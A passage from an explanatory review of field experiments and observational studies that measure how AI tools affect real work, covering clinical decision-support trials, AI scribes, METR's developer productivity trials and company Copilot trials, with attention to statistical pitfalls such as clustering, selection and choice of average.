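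Simulated users are also useful for screening agents early. Because they are usually more cooperative than people, an agent that does badly with them will probably do badly with people too, although the hardest shop tasks were an exception. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) similarly recommends using models to judge charts and graphs when exploring early designs and comparing options quickly, but not for the final evaluation. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents on a broad set of tasks with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

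Simulation alone cannot show how often an agent will succeed with a company's own customers, whether those customers will want to use it again, or how much a model improves a doctor's decisions. A simulated doctor who accepts 90% of a good model's advice will benefit more than one who accepts 60%, and the researcher can produce either doctor by changing the prompt.

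## What have field experiments in clinics shown?

Field experiments in clinics involve real patients and the clinicians responsible for treating them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed more than 9,000 patients in Kenya to find out whether they recovered better when their clinician had access to a model. Other trials have measured the quality of notes, the length of consultations or the time doctors spend writing.

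### How researchers build a trial in working clinics

Researchers first decide whom to randomise. If they randomise patients, each doctor treats people in both groups, so differences between doctors largely cancel out. This works well for a chatbot that interviews patients in the waiting room, but badly for a model that the doctor uses herself, because what she learns from it with one patient may change how she treats the next. If that happens, the groups become more alike and the measured effect is smaller than the real one.

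Randomising clinicians reduces leakage, although colleagues in the same building still talk to each other. Randomising whole clinics reduces it further, but a trial with 16 clinics then has only eight in each group, and the two groups may differ considerably by chance. Both methods are forms of cluster randomisation, which assigns all the patients of a clinician or clinic to the same group. Researchers can also give everyone the tool and randomise the starting date. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a trial of this kind for an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the notes. The 66 clinicians received it in three waves of 22.

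The outcome should matter to patients and occur often enough to compare the groups. Follow-up has to last long enough for a benefit to appear, but researchers lose touch with more patients as time passes. The people who collect and judge the outcomes should not know which clinicians had access to the model.

Researchers use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not people used the model. Leaving out clinicians who ignored the model would undo the randomisation, because those who remain may be keener or more careful. The result is therefore the effect of offering the model, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it.

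Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, gave 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of two AI scribes or neither. Physicians who were offered the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, although they used it in only 29.5% of visits. If Nabla saved no time in the other visits, it saved about 32% (9.5 / 0.295) in the visits where they used it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the scribe needs the 9.5% figure, but a doctor deciding whether to switch it on may care more about the 32%.

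### Why 9,350 patients can count as 4,900

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, partly because one clinician refers people to hospital early and another rarely does. A second patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of someone else. The design effect measures this loss:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes of the same clinician's patients are. ρ is 0 if those outcomes are no more alike than those of any two patients, and 1 if they are identical.

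The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians, or about 91 patients per clinician. With an illustrative ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial then provides as much information as one with about 4,900 independent patients, and its confidence intervals are about 38% wider than if all 9,347 patients were independent.

Recruiting more patients per clinician soon adds little information. With the same ρ of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients from 103 clinicians would provide no more information than 10,300 independent patients (103 / 0.01). Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 when they planned the trial, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006. The formula assumes that clinicians see similar numbers of patients, and the effective sample size is smaller if they do not.

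### The Kenyan trial

The trial took place in 16 of Penda Health's private primary care facilities in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are led by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Agweyu and colleagues randomly gave 52 officers access to a tool called AI Consult, while 51 worked without it. As an officer filled in the patient's electronic record, GPT-4o processed the entries and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

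The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported event.

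Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for facility and clinical officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). When failures are this rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so the adjusted risk was about 23% lower with the model, or about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

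### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, which slightly favours the control group. The adjusted and unadjusted results can favour different groups because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the facilities. Zimmerman, the busiest facility, contributed 1,088 patients to the model group and 401 to the control group. Pipeline contributed 90 and 585, and Kawangware 329 and 24.

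The table shows how this can happen, with invented numbers for two facilities. In both, the model lowers the failure rate by a fifth.

| Treatment failures | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Facility where failures are common | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Facility where failures are rare | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 96 of 4,500 (2.1%) |

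The model group looks worse overall because more of its patients attended the facility where failures are common. Similarly, if one busy officer has many failures, the raw rate includes them all, but the adjusted analysis can attribute some of them to that officer.

The adjusted result is the better estimate, because the study randomised officers rather than patients, and Agweyu and colleagues mention no matching of officers within facilities. But it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures, about 12 per facility and two per officer. The estimates for 14 of the 16 facilities favoured the tool, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because that analysis pulls each facility's estimate towards the average, especially where there are few failures.

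### Departures from the plan

Working clinics rarely follow a research plan exactly. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 921 departures from their study plan. In 570 cases, a patient saw an officer who had not agreed to take part, and in 306 cases more than one officer was involved, for instance because a shift ended. Another 45 occurred because a faulty setting briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool.

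According to the article's methods section, patients who saw an officer from the wrong group stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis, but the results leave out 254 encounters where the group was in doubt. This inconsistency probably matters little. At the overall failure rate, 254 encounters would contain about five failures, and the two groups lost similar numbers (130 and 124). The patients nobody could reach are a slightly greater concern, because there were 61 in the model group and only 29 in the control group.

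### Better notes and an uncertain effect on patients

The tool clearly improved officers' notes. In an expert review of notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some notes may have improved more than the care they described. The trial found no clear differences in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

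The quality of notes is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured result that stands in for one that matters more, in this case recovery. It is a good surrogate only if improving the notes with this particular tool also leads to better recovery. A correlation between the two is not enough, because it could arise if careful officers both write good notes and treat patients well. A program could then improve the notes without changing the treatment.

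An improvement in treatment may not show up in patients' recovery. About 98% of the control group had no treatment failure, since many common illnesses get better without the ideal prescription. *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* describes an older trial, by Hicks and colleagues, of a decision support system without a language model, covering 2,111 patients with high blood pressure. Prescribing in line with guidelines rose from 5% to 7%, too small a change to have much effect on the average patient outcome, and blood pressure control was no better after 18 months.

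Officers also left much of the advice unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Following more of the advice would also have carried risk. Agweyu and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined an earlier deployment in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of those, the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, some of which may overlap with the 115, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases.

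### An earlier study in the same network

Penda had introduced AI Consult shortly before the trial. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied that introduction as a quality-improvement project in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The study covered 15 of the clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, so 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

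To measure errors, the researchers gave 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, the records of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know that the study involved an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main period, from March onwards. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and that about 50% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. Two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29), so the exact error rates are doubtful.

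The raters also saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of record showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the raters' assessments. Korom and colleagues suggest that when a language model checks clinicians' notes, the clinicians may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. The adjusted difference in the later trial was the same size, about five patients per 1,000, but the two studies used different outcomes and many of the same staff.

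Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), possibly because they were satisfied with getting the drugs they wanted. If so, a tool that improves prescribing could make a clinic look worse on this measure.

OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters were blinded, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the results. The later trial, sponsored by the health charity PATH, also found better notes, though Korom and other Penda staff were among its authors.

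Penda's managers did more to promote the tool in the earlier study. From March, they coached clinicians and showed each one how often he or she left red alerts unresolved compared with colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% before this effort began and 13% afterwards. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. The median visit in the earlier study lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, while in the later trial it lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

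Because the trial began enrolling patients only four days after the study ended, some of its control officers had probably just used the tool. Korom and colleagues found signs that users learned from it, as the share of users' visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. If control officers retained what they had learned, the trial underestimated the tool's benefit for clinicians who have never used it.

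### Checking the notes against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better notes mean better care, in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The patients were real and the raters had examined them, but this was not a full field experiment because the model never affected anyone's care.

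Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported in 95% of cases that the feedback helped them provide better care. However, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −4 to 2). Slightly fewer plans lacked a necessary medicine, but tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

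Three senior academic physicians then reviewed the written notes of 59 patients. Their ratings showed that the feedback lowered the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. Ratings by the physicians who had met those patients showed a reduction of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. With only 59 patients, part of this gap could be due to chance. The two groups disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians on site may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment would not work.

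Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. About 10.9% of the patients assessed for anaemia had it, and health workers' plans failed to order the test for almost all of them. These missed cases made up 10.0% of all patients assessed before the feedback and 9.8% after it. The share of patients with an unnecessary anaemia test rose by 5 percentage points. The model could only read what the health worker had written down, so it had little chance of catching a sign that the health worker missed.

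### Trials that measured time and experience

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearly positive result from two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to three groups. Before seeing a specialist, patients in two of the groups talked to a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the doctor, one group on their own and the other with help from staff. The third group went straight to the consultation.

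Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for the control group, a reduction of 28.7%. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report, which left a net saving of roughly 65 seconds per patient. The patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they talked for longer in total than the control group.

The ratings are harder to interpret. Doctors rated the chatbot's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care and the control reports 1.73, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients who used the chatbot found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44), but they knew which group they were in. Tao and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot changed doctors' decisions, and they did not measure whether patients recovered better.

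Of the two scribes in the Los Angeles trial, only Nabla clearly saved time. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that documentation time fell by 41 seconds for physicians with Nabla and by 18 seconds for those who kept writing their own notes, a difference of 23 seconds. Physicians offered DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less time on notes than the control group, with a confidence interval from 9.4% less to 5.9% more. This interval overlaps widely with Nabla's, so the trial does not show that Nabla is better than DAX Copilot.

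| Trial | Assigned by chance | Outcome | Result with the tool (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers | Treatment failure | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers | Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Odds ratio 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Korom and colleagues | 106 clinicians | Treatment errors in the notes | 13% fewer (7% to 18%) |
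| Tao and colleagues | 2,069 patients | Length of consultation | 29% shorter (23% to 35%) |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 238 physicians in three groups | Time spent writing notes | 9.5% less (1.8% to 17.2%) |

The clear effects are on what the tool changes directly, such as the notes and the time spent on them. Recovery also depends on the clinician's decisions, the patient's behaviour and the course of the illness. Saving time can be worthwhile even if recovery does not improve, particularly in crowded hospitals.

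### What a null result rules out

The Kenyan trial did not find a statistically significant effect on treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1% (an odds ratio of 0.49). That odds ratio lies outside the confidence interval, so the trial is good evidence against a benefit that large. A reduction of a quarter or no effect would both fit the data well.

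The finding is also specific to the trial's conditions. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere. Two weeks is too short to see most of the benefit of treating diabetes or high blood pressure. The tool used GPT-4o. Models had far outscored Kenyan clinicians on written vignettes, but the trial tested what happened when officers could follow or ignore a model's advice.

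In the model group, 14 patients were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the control group, an odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. Reviewers attributed none of these admissions or deaths to the tool, but with so few events, the trial could have missed a substantial increase in serious harm.

Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 120,000 patients, even without allowing for clustering, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter in admissions and deaths, from 0.37% to 0.27%.

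Trials can be much smaller if they focus on patients at high risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial, with 15,965 hospital patients, that tested a program that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors about patients who are likely to die. The program is not a language model. Deaths within 90 days fell from 4.3% to 3.6%, mainly because fewer of the high-risk patients died. If 4% of patients die without the tool, the same formula shows that a trial would need about 10,600 patients to detect a one-quarter fall in deaths. Researchers could therefore test a language model's effect on survival more easily on a hospital ward than in general primary care.

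## Why do field experiments with software developers disagree?

Software developers finish many tasks within hours, so an experiment on how AI affects their work needs far fewer people than a trial that measures hospital deaths. Even so, published experiments have found opposite effects. In one field experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In three others at large companies, developers who adopted an AI assistant completed on average 26% more tasks per week.

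### Sixteen developers in their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of these trials, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

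Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes, divided into tasks of up to about two hours. She forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether she could use AI for that task. If she could, she was free to choose any tool, or none. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Each developer later reported the hours she had spent, including time on corrections after another developer had reviewed her code.

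The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time:

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Including the forecast removes much of the noise, because big tasks take longer with or without AI. The logarithm makes β a proportional change, so a 50% overrun counts equally for short and long tasks. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is *e*^β. In this trial β was about 0.172, so the ratio was about 1.19.

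### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten.

The developers knew their projects so well that a model could add little, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they had done before. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge needed to change them was not written down where the model could read it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they were too optimistic about it to notice when it did.

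The evidence against the other six possible causes mostly concerns possible faults in the experiment. Screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown as self-reported hours for the same tasks (25% instead of 24%), which suggests that biased reporting does not explain the result. Developers rarely cheated, using AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings where the researchers had forbidden it. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were also slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor is an unlikely cause.

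It is unclear whether practice would have helped. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours, and including that developer's tasks brings the estimated effect for the experienced group to roughly zero. With 16 participants, all such comparisons are weak, and Becker and colleagues call them speculative. They also say AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

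### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts made less accurate forecasts, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The tasks that the developers expected to take longer usually did (a correlation of about 0.6), and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. To judge that effect, a developer has to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for less time, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

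Self-estimates have since risen. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. Both answers can be right, because people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but she might never have built it by hand because her project hardly needs it.

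Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The trial doesn't prove them wrong, because its participants were different people doing different work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

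### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

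METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers these data only very weak evidence of how much more. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when they were paid and could choose their own tasks, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

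METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusal more common. The two trials are also harder to compare because the tools, the pay and most of the participants differed.

Time measurements had also become less reliable. By late 2025, many developers were doing something else while their agents worked alone for long stretches. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, which then works for 50 minutes while she fixes another bug. If she reports 55 minutes for the agent's task, AI looks much slower than it was for her.

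### How withheld tasks lower the average

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 60% on 30 of them and by 5% on the other 70. She withholds 20 of the 30 tasks with the large saving.

| | All her tasks | Tasks she submits |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where AI saves 60% | 30 | 10 |
| Tasks where AI saves 5% | 70 | 70 |
| Average saving | 21.5% | 11.9% |

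If she withheld no tasks, the average would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5, or 21.5%. The trial measures (10 × 60 + 70 × 5) / 80, or about 12%. Random assignment can't correct the difference, because the coin toss only applies to tasks that she submits. The 12% is correct for those 80 tasks, and more tasks chosen in the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 12%, not move it towards 21.5%.

Nobody knows how large this effect was in METR's trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a time saving of 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, so the 12% may be too high.

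TFD also made a rough adjustment for selection, which gave 20%. The adjustment assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were close to the highest in the data. Half is probably too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 20% of tasks were missing, as in the example, and AI would have saved 60% on each, the true average would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 60, or about 17%. But the 60% is invented, and the trial has no data to estimate it from.

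METR has since tried designs that do not ask anyone to give up AI. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and the researchers randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot compared two models, it does not show how much either improves on working without AI. It is also an experimental simulation rather than a field experiment, because the researchers set the task.

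METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed the pace of a whole company's progress without running an experiment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. That pace also depends on computing power and staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

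### Company trials that counted completed work

The trials with the more favourable result took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. The companies randomly chose which developers or teams got access first to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested how to complete the code a developer was typing. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data on 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Two of the six authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

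Their main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the code. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

That figure is the effect on developers who adopted Copilot because they were offered it. Many ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. To account for this, Cui and colleagues divided the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in adoption, which gives a larger figure than the effect of the offer itself. The same adjustment can be used for doctors who use an AI scribe in only some visits.

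The estimates from the three trials were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by its precision, so Microsoft's has about 64% of the weight in the average. The manufacturer had the most developers, but its estimate has only 6% of the weight, partly because all of them got access within about six weeks. The average excludes another Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the average to 21%.

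Some developers in these trials were also unwilling to work without AI. Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access.

### Where the trials differ

| | METR, early 2025 | METR, from August 2025 | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned by chance | Tasks | Tasks | Developers or teams |
| Outcome | Hours per task | Hours per task | Pull requests per week |
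| Participants | 16 experts on their own projects | 57 open-source developers | Company staff, from junior to senior |
| Typical tool | Chat and agent in a code editor | More independent agents | Code completion |
| Result with AI | 19% more time | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) | 26% more pull requests among adopters |

**The unit of assignment** determines which effects a trial can detect. Randomising tasks largely cancels out differences between developers, but the list of tasks is fixed. Only a trial that randomises developers can detect whether AI leads them to attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. Such a trial needs many more people because developers differ so much. At Microsoft, the standard deviation of weekly pull requests was larger than the mean.

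Two experiments can get different results from the same work if one counts pull requests and the other measures time. If developers' hours and the size of a pull request stay the same, 26% more pull requests per week means about 21% less time for each (1 / 1.26 = 0.79). But a developer can double her count without doing more work by splitting each change into two. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, though an assistant that writes code quickly might alter those conventions.

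In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They also wrote 47% more lines of code relative to how long the tasks were forecast to take, although this difference could be due to chance. A researcher who measured productivity by lines of code might therefore have reported a large gain.

Experience probably explains part of the disagreement. In the Microsoft data, newer and more junior developers gained more from Copilot, and METR's first participants were highly experienced. But not all the evidence supports this explanation. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and found that they finished it faster with AI. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. The study was an experimental simulation, like the early Copilot experiment in which everyone did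 the same programming task.

The company trials had the more favourable result even though their tool was the oldest and weakest of the three, so better tools can't explain the difference. Better tools more plausibly explain the change between METR's two trials, where returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent gain within a year. But the ten who returned were also the ones still willing to do half their tasks without AI.

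### Two averages from the same data

The 19% figure depends on which average is used. Lijo reran METR's regression on the public data from the first trial and got the same result, but calculated that AI changed the total time spent by 24%.

An example with two tasks shows how both can be correct. Each task would take 100 minutes without AI, but with AI one takes 50 minutes and the other 200. The ratios, 0.5 and 2, cancel out on a logarithmic scale, so a regression on log time shows no change. But the developer has worked 250 minutes instead of 200, or 25% more. The regression estimates the typical proportional change, while the ratio of total times gives more weight to the tasks that took longer with AI.

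Becker and colleagues' formula treats the two as equal, which is correct if times vary equally around the prediction in both conditions. In the trial, times varied slightly more with AI, and Lijo attributes most of the gap between 19% and 24% to this. The ratio of totals is more useful to a manager who pays for hours. For the returning developers in the follow-up, this choice changes the estimated saving from 18% to 25%.

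Becker and colleagues also report a raw difference of 34%, but that number is less useful because the tasks with AI allowed were, by chance, longer to begin with. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks.

An average doesn't show how often AI helped. Each developer did each task only once, so nobody can compare the same task with and without AI. Lijo calculates that, given the data, AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The slowdown is also less certain than the published interval suggests, because the study had only 16 developers. A method better suited to small groups gives an interval from 0.2% less time to 42% more.

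### Time saved and errors missed

All these figures leave out mistakes that surface later. Lijo proposes reporting two numbers together. Time saved is

1 − (average time with AI / average time without AI),

where the time includes everything up to handing over the finished work. Excess escaped errors are the share of finished products that contain an error when people use AI, minus the share when they do not. To measure them, somebody has to inspect the work from both groups without knowing which is which.

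Lijo illustrates the problem with two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving two wrong figures in the brief. Measured by completion time alone, the second analyst saved 93% of the time and the first saved 62%. But the first analyst spent the extra 28 minutes checking and correcting the draft. If a colleague later needs more than 28 minutes to find the second analyst's errors and repair the consequences, the first analyst saved more time overall.

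Lijo tested this with language models as the reviewers. When 30% of the drafts contained an error but the reviewer was told that only 3% did, it skipped checking entirely in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, none of the final briefs did. The experiment shows that misplaced trust can make work faster but worse even when the reviewer can find the errors, though it is not direct evidence about people.

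The developer trials contain only indirect evidence on this point. In METR's first trial, developers spent about 15 minutes per task on corrections after review when they used AI and about 10 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. At Microsoft, reviewers approved Copilot users' pull requests somewhat more often. At Accenture, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

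With more capable tools, colleagues may do much of the checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 companies as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both tools increased coding productivity, but the companies' software output rose by less. After agents arrived, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A trial that measured time only until the developer submitted her code would have counted her time savings but not the extra time spent on review.

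## What can be learned by observing real use without an experiment?

The 718 companies in Chen and Stratton's study chose for themselves when to adopt AI coding tools. Studies like this can follow many more people than a trial, often for years, but they have no randomly chosen control group. Early adopters often differ from everyone else, so the researcher needs some other way to estimate what would have happened without the model.

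| Source of evidence | What the researcher observes | What replaces the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Case study | One organisation's work in detail | How people did the work before, and their own explanations |
| Usage logs | Requests, answers and ratings | Often nothing, sometimes other users or earlier months |
| Staggered rollout | Results as groups get access at different times | Groups still waiting for access |
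| Administrative records | Pay, hours and jobs | Similar people who do not use the model |
| Survey | Reported use and benefit | Each respondent's guess about working without the model |

### A case study in a finance department

*Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (Koraag, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the finance department of Getinge, a Swedish medical technology company, where controllers write short comments that explain changes in orders and sales. The researchers built two systems to draft these comments, one using GPT-4o and the other a small open model on an ordinary office computer. Two controllers reviewed 20 drafts from each system. They found the language professional, but some drafts left out important causes or named the wrong region, and all would have needed checking before publication.

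Koraag and colleagues call their work a field study in the ABC framework. The label fits the early stage, when they met with controllers and mapped how the department prepared its reports. The review of the drafts was closer to a judgment study, because the controllers rated them outside their normal reporting. Ratings from two controllers in one department can't establish how accurate such systems are in general.

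The study's most useful findings are about the workplace. The department's rules prohibited sharing unpublished financial information with outside companies, so the researchers had to use anonymised or synthetic data. They dropped one of three planned tasks because its data came in too many formats to disguise realistically. A benchmark might rank GPT-4o above the local model, but it would not show that the department couldn't give GPT-4o its real figures.

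*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) warns that pilots at a single site rarely generalise. Other companies can still learn from an obstacle like Getinge's confidentiality rule, because they can easily check whether they have a similar rule.

### Answers that clinicians rejected

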